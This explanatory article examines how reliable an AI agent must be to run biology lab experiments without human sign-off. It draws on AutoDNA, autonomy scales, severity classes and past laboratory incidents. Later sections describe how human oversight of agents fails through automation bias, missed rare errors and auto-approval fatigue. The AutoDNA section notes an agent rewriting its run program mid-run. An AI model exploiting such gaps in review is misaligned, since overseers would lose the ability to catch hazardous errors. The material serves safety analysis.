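# How reliable must an AI agent be to run laboratory experiments without human sign-off?

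## What does it mean for an AI agent to run experiments without human sign-off?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by planning steps and using tools. In a laboratory, the tools are instruments such as pipetting robots, heaters, centrifuges and DNA sequencers. Laboratories have used robots since the 1980s, but people wrote the instructions. With an agent, a user can type a request in ordinary language, and the agent designs the experiment, programs the instruments and interprets the readings.

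A run is one experiment carried out from start to finish. Human sign-off means that a qualified person approves each run before the instruments start. In autonomous execution, the agent plans a run and starts it without anyone's approval. The run still counts as autonomous if people set the goal and stocked the laboratory. A mistake in the plan takes a few minutes to fix if a person catches it before the run, but once a robot is carrying out the plan, the same mistake can spoil samples, break equipment or expose someone to an infection.

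### From request to result

AutoDNA, a laboratory for DNA and RNA work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, illustrates the whole process, which several agents share. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described its design. *Nature* published a later version of the paper on 4 November 2026, as 江 reported in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (2026).

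In one request in the 2025 paper, a user asked for a test that detects a chosen stretch of DNA by copying it at a constant temperature, with a fluorescence reading every five minutes and any sample above 3,000 counted as positive. A planning agent turned this into a three-step protocol: mix the reagents, incubate, and measure. For less familiar experiments, the planning agent also uses an agent that searches the literature, and it drops any procedure that needs reagents the laboratory does not have.

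A programming agent then wrote the instrument code. AutoDNA reduces each instrument to a few basic commands; a thermal cycler, which heats and cools tubes, has one for setting the temperature and one for starting. The agent wrote a working program when it had these commands, but only pseudocode that no instrument could execute when it didn't. In the working program, it also closed the tube lids before incubation, a step the request had not mentioned.

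Before anything moves, the *Nature* version of AutoDNA runs the code in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes and checks labware positions and instrument settings. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who wrote a commentary on the paper, pointed to an experiment in which the simulation caught code that would have measured fluorescence before the sample container was in the instrument, according to 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. But a simulation can only catch what it models, so it could miss contamination and sample mix-ups, two of the hazards described in *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026). These hazards can also cause silent errors, which go unnoticed at the time because the run looks normal.

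During the physical run, another agent allocates instruments among users and can have the program changed. In one trial, the heater was in use for someone else's experiment, so the agents paused, rewrote the code to use a thermal cycler instead, and continued. This saved time, but it also means the program that finishes a run may differ from the one a person would have read at the start.

After the measurement, the planning agent either reports the result or chooses another run. Wu and colleagues had the system improve a method of making DNA with enzymes. Over successive rounds, it picked a washing buffer, added a surfactant and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients, and the yield per step rose from 93.0% to 98.0%. It then tried a shorter reaction, the yield fell slightly, and it stopped.

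People can intervene at every stage, though what they can do differs:

| Stage | What a person can do |
|---|---|
| Goal | Refuse or narrow the request |
| Protocol | Approve or correct the organisms, reagents, quantities and steps |
| Instrument code and simulated check | Inspect the program and any warnings |
| Start of the run | Give or withhold sign-off |
| Physical run | Watch the instruments; pause or stop them |
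| Measurement | Judge whether the result is believable |
| Choice of the next run | Approve it, or set limits on the choice in advance |

A laboratory can stop requiring sign-off at the start of each run and keep all its other controls. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), for instance, a researcher approved a whole campaign of chemical measurements, and the agent then chose each measurement within the approved limits. The agent could not change those limits, and it could reach the instrument only through laboratory software that validated and logged every request. If each measurement counts as a run, this is already autonomous execution, because no one approved the measurements individually.

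Stopping can also be automatic. When two Shanghai organisations connected an agent to a liquid chromatograph in November 2026, the software suspended all later commands if the instrument's status was abnormal or a required condition was missing, according to 上海科技's *AI4S走进真实实验室，上海打通自主实验关键一环* (2026). People still did most of the weighing, mixing, filtering and carrying of samples between instruments.

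### What people still did at AutoDNA

In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA wrote a digital message into 78 strands of DNA and read it back, which took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware steps. Sina (新浪网) reported that people mainly cleared away waste and restocked reagents and consumables during the run, when the system prompted them.

People contributed much more to the project as a whole. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, stepped in after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations also involved only nucleic acids, not cells or animals.

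*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes autonomy more carefully, replacing the single word "autonomous" with four questions: who chooses the scientific objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles physical execution and recovery, and who determines whether the evidence supports the claim. At AutoDNA, the user chose the objective and the agents chose the experiments. Robots did the physical work, and people occasionally helped them recover. People and software shared the interpretation.

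The part about recovery matters most for safety. Fox and Martens note in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (2026) that automated systems can be brittle when they encounter clogs, precipitates or contamination that an experienced technician handles routinely. An engineer who comes in to free a jammed robot may also notice a leak, so a laboratory that has always had such visits has little evidence about what would happen without them.

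### Kinds and levels of autonomy

Most laboratory robots are scripted automation. They repeat a fixed protocol, often very well, but a new assay or plate layout can require re-engineering the system, as Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* explains. Engineers can check the script once and then watch for wear and drift.

A self-driving laboratory uses each result to select the next experiment. Ross King, whose robot Eve established this approach in drug discovery, describes the cycle in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026): the system selects an experiment, translates it into a protocol, executes it, analyses the data, updates its model, and repeats. The algorithm that selects experiments need not be a language model, and it typically works within a range of conditions that people have set beforehand.

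A "cloud laboratory" is one that users access over the internet, submitting experiments as code and receiving data back. The user can be a person or a program. For example, OpenAI and Ginkgo put a language model in charge of experiments in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

In an agent-run laboratory, a language model turns a goal into a plan and into commands for the instruments. AutoDNA is one such laboratory, and Eve became another when researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave it language models and used it to study brewer's yeast, as Wik reported in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (2026). These laboratories differ from others in terms of safety because the agent can write a protocol that nobody has tested before, so checking a fixed script in advance is no longer enough.

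Several authors have ranked laboratories by autonomy, mostly borrowing from the levels for self-driving cars. King uses six levels. At level 0 the AI is an ordinary computational tool, and at level 1 it performs one bounded task, such as analysing data. At level 2 it links several tasks and may propose experiments, but people still repeatedly make selections, give approval and pass on information. At level 3 it selects and runs experiments by itself, but people define the question and the set of allowed actions. At level 4 it does this across a research programme and sets subsidiary questions itself, and at level 5 it does open-ended science without human intervention in the discovery process. People normally stop signing off on each run between levels 2 and 3.

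The same level number can mean different things on different scales. Level 3 is a cloud laboratory in which people still direct the strategy on Fox and Martens' scale, but on Ginkgo Bioworks' scale, level 3 means that scientists write the experimental plan and an agent has it carried out. A rule permitting "level 3 operation" would therefore permit quite different things depending on the scale. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) rejects the highest level of autonomy for large national facilities as an unacceptable operational risk, because a failure at a shared experimental station is costly and users' experiments vary so much.

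### Biosafety and biosecurity

How much harm a mistake can do depends heavily on what the laboratory is handling. Biologists grade laboratories in four biosafety levels, each with stricter containment than the one below. Level 1 is for organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, such as brewer's yeast, and allows work on an open bench. Level 2 is for microbes that cause moderately hazardous disease, such as *Salmonella*; laboratories restrict access and use a ventilated cabinet for procedures likely to create infectious droplets. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and requires controlled inward airflow. Level 4 is for microbes such as Ebola virus, which staff handle in sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body suits with their own air supply.

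Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure and release, while biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse, and the two require different checks. Turner observes that AutoDNA's simulation addresses execution errors, whereas screening for misuse requires a separate assessment of the proposed work. Reliability is chiefly a matter of biosafety, because a perfectly reliable agent would also carry out malicious requests without error. AutoDNA's critics and builders have also argued over how much human oversight it needs.

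### Reliability and capability

Engineers define reliability as a probability. Electropedia's *reliability* entry, which reproduces the international vocabulary, defines it as the probability of performing as required for a given time interval, under given conditions, which include the mode of operation, the environment and the maintenance. The definition in the *Reliability* entry from ERA, the European Union's railway agency, allows the interval to be measured in units of use such as cycles or kilometres, so an agent's reliability can be stated per run. In the NASA primer *What is reliability?*, Adams counts a reliability statement as complete only when it gives the probability, the intended function, the time and the conditions. "The agent is 98% reliable" gives only the probability. A complete statement would be that this version of the agent, preparing plates of non-infectious samples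 on these instruments, finishes a run correctly with probability 0.98.

Capability is what a system can do at its best. AI researchers often measure it by giving an agent *k* attempts at a task and checking whether at least one succeeds. A stricter test is whether all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.1³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of succeeding ten times in a row. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds a substantial gap between the two measures in practice.

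In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) split reliability into four dimensions: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated attempts, whether it copes with disturbances, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, neither set in a laboratory, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. These models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, so the gap between capability and reliability may have changed.

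One of their measures scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its probability of success. Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time and score differently. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth scores 1, while an agent that fails at random one time in ten on every task scores 0.64. A laboratory could license the first agent by excluding the task it fails, but excluding tasks would not make the second agent more reliable.

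All the calculations that follow use an invented laboratory at biosafety level 2, where an agent plans 10,000 runs a year. An agent that got 90% of them right would be valuable as an assistant, because a scientist could read its drafts and repair or discard the bad ones with much less work than writing them all by hand. Without sign-off, the same agent would send 1,000 faulty runs a year to the instruments, about four every working day. Most might only waste reagents. A serious error is one that could injure or infect someone, or release hazardous material, if nothing else stopped it. If one in a hundred faulty runs contained a serious error, there would be ten a year.

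Errors do more harm in a closed loop, because a false result can influence the choice of the next experiment. If a series of 20 runs is sound only when every run is, an agent that gets each run right 90% of the time will produce a sound series about 12% of the time. A 90% chance of completing a procedure of 11,382 steps without a fault requires each step to fail no more than about once in 108,000 times, if faults are independent and nothing corrects them. AutoDNA's recovery of its message shows that the system can complete such a procedure, but one success is weak evidence of how often it would. Zhou Mo, who leads software development for the instrument side of the Shanghai project, told 上海科技 that a success rate of 70 or 80% would not be good enough for robot arms that handle samples.

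A laboratory that wants to drop sign-off therefore needs something like a licence that permits a named version of an agent to work without sign-off on each run, within a stated operating scope of organisms, materials, instruments, volumes and procedures. The licence has to set a maximum rate for each class of error. It also has to specify what evidence would show that the agent stays below that rate, given that the worst errors should be too rare to turn up in a short trial. Finally, it has to set out a validation regime that covers who tests the agent, what happens when the model or an instrument changes, and who can withdraw the permission.

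## Which errors matter, and how bad can each be?

Suppose two agents each make an error in 1% of runs. In the example laboratory, with 10,000 runs a year, each would produce 100 faulty runs. The first agent's errors only waste reagents. Five of the second agent's errors send live bacteria to an open bench, and the rest waste reagents. Both agents would get the same score on a benchmark that counts only successes, but only the first is a candidate for working without sign-off.

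A single error rate also depends on which runs go into the average. In the autumn of 2021 Immensa, a private laboratory in Wolverhampton, wrongly reported about 39,000 COVID-19 tests as negative. According to Health Business' *Errors at Wolverhampton testing lab led to incorrect reporting*, this was about 10% of the samples the laboratory tested in that period, but 0.3% of the samples in the national programme. An agent's overall error rate could hide a problem in the same way. If 500 of its 10,000 runs involved pathogens and it made 50 dangerous errors in them, its error rate on that work would be 10%, but those errors would add only 0.5 percentage points to its overall rate.

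### Four severity classes

A laboratory can avoid both problems by counting errors separately according to the harm they could do:

| Class | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wasted run or false result | A blocked pipette tip leaves a sample out of a test |
| 2 | Damaged equipment | A robot arm hits a lid that should have been closed |
| 3 | Exposure or injury of a worker | Live *Salmonella* reaches an open bench |
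| 4 | Harm beyond the laboratory | An infected worker passes a virus to other people |

An error's class depends on the worst outcome it could plausibly cause if nothing else stopped it. Classifying errors by their actual outcomes would give a careless but lucky laboratory an excellent record. Serious errors are those in classes 3 and 4.

### From a wrong plan to a physical event

An agent's mistake begins as a wrong number, name or location in a plan. Each resulting command may be valid by itself, so the instruments carry it out. D.J. Kleinbaum of Emerald Cloud Lab, quoted in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024), considers it a strength of cloud laboratories that they perform experiments exactly to specification, but this also means that nobody adjusts a bad plan halfway through. The robots may not detect the mistake either,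 since *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) describes most robot handling in self-driving laboratories as lacking real-time error detection.

The best-documented examples come from laboratories run by people. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined 21 incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories failed to make dangerous pathogens harmless before moving them to a less protected area. An agent could cause incidents like most of these with a small mistake in a plan.

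The simplest error is a wrong volume. At one academic institution, the protocol called for too little of the inactivating chemical, and live samples left high containment. An agent could make the same mistake by writing 20 microlitres instead of 200, and the robot would dispense exactly 20. This is a class 3 error for most pathogens.

Swapped samples can be worse. In December 2014, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mixed up live and inactivated Ebola samples and sent the live ones to a laboratory with weaker containment. Nobody caught the disease, but Ebola spreads between people, so the error belongs in class 4. A robot can swap samples by getting a single rack position wrong.

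Some chemicals are safe until they are mixed. Guanidine thiocyanate, an ingredient of some liquids used to transport swabs, gives off cyanide gas on contact with bleach, which some automated analysers use. The FDA, the US medical regulator, had reports of these potentially hazardous interactions but none of injuries. CDC's *Important Update about Molecular Transport Media (MTM) and Cyanide Gas* (2020) warned that one such liquid had a label on its boxes but not on its vials. An agent planning from an incomplete inventory could easily combine such a liquid with bleach, which would be a class 3 error.

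An agent might also assign work to too low a containment level. In June 2014, CDC researchers moved anthrax samples they believed were dead to a less protected laboratory, potentially exposing up to 70 staff. The agency mainly blamed the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. An agent that trusted the word "inactivated" in a database could make the same class 3 error.

Inactivation can also fail when the plan looks sound. Staff at one university heated dangerous bacteria in a block that had not reached the right temperature, and did not check that the bacteria were dead because they had done the step "thousands of times" without trouble. Published methods are not always safe to copy. Researchers reported in 2004 that a commercial buffer inactivated certain pathogens, but others later found that it failed to inactivate Ebola virus in 67% of samples. GAO found at least one laboratory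 whose policy was to use the buffer without checking the result. An agent that takes its methods from the literature could make the same mistake, which would be a class 3 or 4 error depending on the pathogen.

Errors in waste disposal and shutdown get less attention because they come after the interesting part of an experiment. A plan that put unsterilised live culture in the ordinary waste could expose waste collectors to it, which would be a class 4 error. An agent that switched instruments halfway through, as AutoDNA's did, could leave on a heater it had stopped using. That would be class 2 if it only ruined the heater, and class 3 if it could burn someone.

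GAO found that six of the 21 incidents involved protocols that were flawed or that researchers had not tested in their own laboratory, while four happened because researchers did not follow protocols that worked. Robots should prevent many failures to follow a protocol, but an agent that constantly writes new protocols has more chances to write a flawed one.

### The same slip with a different organism

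Suppose the heating step fails and the organism survives. If it is brewer's yeast, the worst likely result is a contaminated experiment, so the error is in class 1. If it is *Salmonella*, a worker could fall ill, so the error is in class 3. If it is the SARS coronavirus, the error is in class 4, as it was in China in 2004, when incompletely inactivated samples exposed two researchers to the virus. They passed it on to others, causing several infections and one death. None of the 21 US incidents, however, led to a known infection.

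The agent could make the same mistake, in the same line of code, in all three cases. Trials with yeast can therefore show how often an agent gets a heating step wrong, but not how severe that error would be in work with pathogens.

### Silent errors

Some failures are obvious. When a rack jams or a sample spills at the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in California, work stops and a graduate student gets an alert and can try to fix the problem remotely, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Other errors trigger no alert. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* lists contamination, sample mix-ups, gradual drift and ambiguous instructions among the problems that can invalidate a sound plan.

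Staff at the Immensa laboratory set the wrong threshold for how much virus counted as a positive result, and the equipment automatically applied it to sample after sample. The wrong results looked like ordinary negatives. The clue came from people outside the laboratory, who had tested positive at home but kept getting negative results from Immensa. The UK Health Security Agency's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* covers 417,000 tests between 2 September and 12 October 2021.

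A false result would normally be in class 1, but here people acted on it. Hounsome, Herr and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative SARS-CoV-2 test results*, estimated that the false negatives led to about 55,000 extra infections, or roughly 1.5 for each wrong result. The figure comes from a model and is quite uncertain, with a range of 6,000 to 34,000 for additional reportable cases. Even so, a laboratory should put a false result in class 4 if people outside will base medical decisions on it.

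Automation makes silent errors worse because it can repeat one mistake many times. The example laboratory does about 40 runs per working day, so a fault that went unnoticed for six weeks could affect 1,200 runs. The average error rate doesn't show this risk. If each run independently had a 0.1% chance of an error, the laboratory would expect ten errors a year and would rarely see more than 20. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance that a bad setting enters a template the agent uses for 1,000 runs. The average is still ten errors a year, but it comes from 1,000 errors in one year out of 100 and none in the rest. In the second case, a trial lasting a few months would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

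### The A-Lab correction

The A-Lab makes inorganic powders. Robots mix and bake the ingredients, and software identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) made the laboratory famous. It reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, a success rate of 71%.

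Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised doubts about the analysis, and published a critique with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the A-Lab's predictions ignored compositional disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. He said about two thirds of the predicted materials were ordered versions of disordered compounds that chemists already knew. He also called the software's fitting of the X-ray patterns "completely novice human level", and thought the laboratory had probably discovered nothing. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied that a person could do a better fit, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

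The correction, which *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* dates to 2026, partly supports both sides. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the software's training data. They then analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. The success rate was therefore 36 out of 57 attempts, or 63%. They also explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The correction upheld most of the identifications but not the claim of scientific novelty, which had attracted the most attention.

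These were class 1 errors and put nobody in danger, but they are instructive because they had a common cause. The robots could have worked for another year without exposing the problem, because the same software would have interpreted every new sample. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) explains that ordinary powder X-ray measurements can reveal disorder only if someone fits both an ordered and a disordered model to the data, and finds that later studies had the same difficulty.

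### The anthrax shipments of 2015

Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, used gamma radiation to kill anthrax spores, which it supplied to laboratories working on defences against biological weapons. On 22 May 2015, a private company reported that a shipment contained live spores. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found that Dugway had prepared 86 lots since 2004, tested every one and issued a "death certificate" for each. Of the 33 lots still in stock, 17 contained live spores. Samples from those 17 had reached 194 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries.

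The routine test missed the spores for several reasons, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, an account of the Pentagon's review. Dugway tested only 5% of each sample, the smallest share at any of the four military laboratories that handled anthrax. It also began the test very soon after irradiation, although injured spores can take longer to start growing.

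Testing 5% of a sample can easily miss live spores. If a sample contains *k* live spores, evenly mixed, the tested portion contains none of them with probability 0.95ᵏ. With ten live spores, the test would miss them all about 60% of the time, even if every spore in the tested portion grew. The sample would need 59 live spores for the test to have a 95% chance of finding one. The U.S. Army points out that the only way to be certain a sample is dead is to test all of it, which leaves nothing to use.

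BuzzFeed reported that Dugway officials told investigators spores survived irradiation 2% to 3% of the time, when the real figure was 21%. When a test found survivors, staff irradiated the sample again until it passed. These repeated failures were warnings, but according to GAO they never prompted a review of the method. Inspectors came every two or three years, but they checked written procedures and cleanliness, not how Dugway produced the spores.

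Investigators disagreed about how far the staff were at fault. The Pentagon's July review concluded that they "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly", according to Defense One's *You’re Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015). The Army's December investigation found that staff did not always follow the rules, and that some had manipulated or carelessly produced documents used to certify the spores as dead. But the Army's investigators could not say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments. The science behind Dugway's protocols was inadequate, so a robot that followed them perfectly might also have shipped live anthrax.

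Nobody became infected, and the Army concluded that the shipments had not put public health at risk. The shipments still belong in class 4 because live spores reached people far from Dugway who thought they were handling dead ones.

### Finding failures in advance

Engineers use hazard analysis to look for failures like these before they happen. In one common method, failure modes and effects analysis, a team asks how each step of a process could fail, what would follow, how bad that would be, and what would reveal the failure. The team then changes the process or adds safeguards, starting with the worst cases.

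In an invented protocol for the example laboratory, a robot inactivates *Salmonella* with heat and a buffer containing guanidine thiocyanate, moves the samples to an open bench for DNA measurement, and cleans up with bleach.

| Step | Possible failure | Effect if nothing stops it | What would reveal it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load samples | Live and inactivated racks swapped | Live bacteria on the bench | Barcode check | 3 |
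| Add buffer | 20 microlitres instead of 200 | Bacteria survive | Weighing the plate | 3 |
| Heat | Block too cool | Bacteria survive | Separate temperature probe | 3 |
| Transfer liquid | Blocked tip | False result | Pressure sensor in the pipette | 1 |
| Move plate | Arm hits an open lid | Broken arm | Robot stops | 2 |
| Clean up | Bleach meets leftover buffer | Cyanide gas | Gas detector, perhaps too late | 3 |

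If the laboratory replaced *Salmonella* with the SARS coronavirus, the first three failures would move to class 4 and the others would stay in their current classes.

Teams often score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. But this single number can give a severe failure (9 × 2 × 2) the same score, 36, as a minor one (2 × 6 × 3). It is safer to sort failures by severity class first, and compare frequency and difficulty of detection only within each class.

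The method also handles combinations of failures poorly, because it usually considers one failure at a time. Dugway's weak test did harm only because the irradiation had left some spores alive. Because an agent can write new protocols, the analysis has to cover everything the agent could do with the instruments and materials in its operating scope. The team has to repeat the analysis whenever someone adds an organism or reagent.

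## How safe are laboratories run by people, and what does a human signature add?

People also send live pathogens to the wrong bench, so an agent can be as safe as they are without being perfect. But a laboratory considering dropping sign-off already has a person checking the agent's plans, so it needs to know how many of the agent's errors that person catches, as well as how often people have accidents when they do the work themselves.

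### Infections, exposures and releases

The most detailed US figures cover only especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola virus, which the Federal Select Agent Program regulates. The programme's report for 2024 records 273 releases, meaning events that exposed a worker or let material escape primary containment. The programme concluded that 231 of these involved exposure at work. Laboratories gave 945 people medical checks or treatment, and none of the releases made anyone ill.

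Only 69 of those 945 people were at organisations registered to handle the materials. The other 876 were at unregistered ones, which include clinical laboratories that may not know what a patient's sample contains until they have worked on it. The registered organisations had 8,902 people approved to handle the materials, so roughly 8 in 1,000 received medical follow-up that year. There is no similar staff count for the unregistered organisations.

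Canada's system covers a wider range of microbes, including those that laboratories handle at biosafety level 2. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents affecting 132 people, with one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. There were 1,052 active licences, so the rate was 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences. The average for 2016 to 2023 was 55.5, and the difference was not statistically significant. The counts for 2016 to 2024 add up to 507 incidents and 14 confirmed infections, or about one infection for every 36 incidents.

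Reviews of published cases cover the whole world, but they can't give an infection rate because they don't count how many people were at risk. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes. One type of *Salmonella* caused half of the infections, and 109 came from a single outbreak among students and laboratory employees in 38 US states. Some children who lived with them also fell ill, so even an ordinary biosafety level 2 organism can cause harm outside the laboratory.

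A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), covered 2000 to 2024 and found 712 infections. It attributed 276 infections and eight deaths to research laboratories, and 227 infections and five deaths to clinical ones. Its total of 712 is more than twice the earlier review's, although it covered only about three more years. This suggests that such totals depend heavily on how reviewers search.

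### Causes

In Canada, investigators cited human factors, such as slips and shortcuts, in 62% of the 2024 incidents, problems with written procedures in 38%, and equipment in 34%. The percentages overlap because most incidents had several causes. Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69.3% of infections to procedural errors, a broad category that includes poor training and the wrong protective equipment.

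Robots would probably prevent fewer than two thirds of accidents. They should prevent some kinds almost completely, since a robot can't infect itself with a needle, and sharp objects were involved in 17 of the 71 Canadian incidents. But Tran and colleagues also describe staff who opened culture plates on an open bench because they didn't know the plates held a dangerous organism. An agent with the same incomplete information could easily send the plates to the same bench.

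Inexperience doesn't explain most of these accidents either. Three quarters of the people affected in Canada were technicians or technologists, with a median of 8.5 years of laboratory experience.

### Accidents that nobody reports

All of these counts are too low, but it is hard to say by how much. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. Of the 309 infections that Blacksell and colleagues found, 238 were in the United States, probably more because of reporting than because its laboratories are unusually dangerous. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds that earlier lists are all incomplete, partly because the case studies behind them rely on self-reporting.

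*Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals*, one of the few direct measurements of underreporting, compared a questionnaire with official accident records at one institute in Brazil. Workers described 29 accidents, but the records contained only 16, so 45% were missing. The sample was small and included falls and headbutts from horses. The records also listed more cuts involving biological material than the workers did, so the questionnaire probably missed some accidents too.

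Canada requires laboratories to report exposures but still can't estimate how many go unreported. Inspectors compare each laboratory's internal records with its official reports, according to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*. They can find accidents that the laboratory recorded but didn't report, but not those that workers never noticed or mentioned. Some exposures also fall outside the legal requirement, such as those involving pathogens in their natural environment. The Public Health Agency of Canada has let laboratories report these voluntarily since November 2021.

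### Why there is no human error rate per run

To compare people with an agent, a laboratory would want the number of serious errors per run, but neither the errors nor the runs have a known total for people. The Canadian rate is counted per licence, and one licence might cover a small teaching laboratory or a large hospital department. Tran and colleagues had no data on the size of each workforce or the number of experiments.

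Without the number of runs, the incident rate per run is very uncertain. If the average Canadian licence covered 100 runs a year, the 2024 rate would be one exposure incident in about 1,500 runs. At 10,000 runs a year, as in the example laboratory, the rate would be one in about 150,000, and the laboratory would expect an incident every 15 years.

The numerator is also wrong. An exposure happens only when safety cabinets, gloves and luck all fail to stop an error, but a serious error counts even when something stops it. If these stopped nine out of ten serious errors, people would make ten times as many as the exposure figures imply, even if they reported every exposure. Comparing an agent's errors in a simulated trial with the accidents in a government report would therefore make the agent look much worse than it is.

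An agent-run laboratory could keep better records, because its software can log every run and every blocked command. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central registry of AI-related biological incidents and near misses. If the registry also collected the number of runs, researchers could calculate the rate of incidents per run, which human laboratories lack.

### Error rates in routine work

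Researchers have measured error rates per task in some neighbouring fields. In *Errors in a Stat Laboratory* (2007), Carraro and Plebani confirmed 160 errors in 51,746 urgent analyses at an Italian hospital laboratory, or about 3 in 1,000. About 62% of the errors happened before the analysis, in steps such as collecting and labelling samples, and 15% happened during it. The researchers started from results that doctors had questioned, so they would have missed errors that produced believable results. Most of the errors they found would not have been serious in the sense used here.

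Nuclear engineers estimate such rates in advance through human reliability analysis, which breaks a job into small actions and gives each a probability of error. The standard early reference, Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), gives a chance of about 3 in 1,000 that someone following a long written checklist will skip a given item. The assumed chance that a second person checking routine work against written instructions will miss an error is 1 in 10. The handbook's values are only a rough guide to laboratories, because they concern control rooms and many are expert judgements.

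The two 3 in 1,000 figures match only by coincidence, since one is per analysis and the other is per item on a list. But both make it implausible that people plan experiments with an error rate of one in a million. If people have very few serious accidents per run, it is probably because their laboratories have other barriers and most mistakes are harmless.

### How well people review AI output

Reading an agent's plan is different from checking a colleague's valve settings, and recent experiments are less encouraging than the handbook. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and looked over the output, but they didn't gather the specific evidence they needed to notice a defect that caused no visible error. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. A laboratory reviewer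 could similarly check every volume in a plan and never ask whether anyone had tested the tube marked "inactivated".

Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw the usual log of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with this display and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

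Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

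*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. In sign-off, the reviewer almost always sees the finished plan first. A laboratory could ask the reviewer to write down the containment level and the riskiest step before opening the plan, though this would take longer.

Errors are harder to spot when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading a protocol isn't the same as searching an image, but serious errors in agent plans might be even rarer, at one in 1,000 plans. A reviewer would then see one every five weeks at the example laboratory's 40 runs a day.

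People also tire of repeated approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and computer files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the user was approving. The sample includes only reported problems, so it can't show how often review works.

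Forty plans a day is far fewer than hundreds of prompts per session, so a laboratory might avoid the worst of this. Still, at ten minutes per plan, review would take one person nearly seven hours, a whole working day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that oversight of individual actions is already under strain, and lists alternatives such as reviewing whole plans and having agents flag irreversible actions. Signing off on a run already means reviewing a whole plan, so it should be under less strain than approval of every pipetting step.

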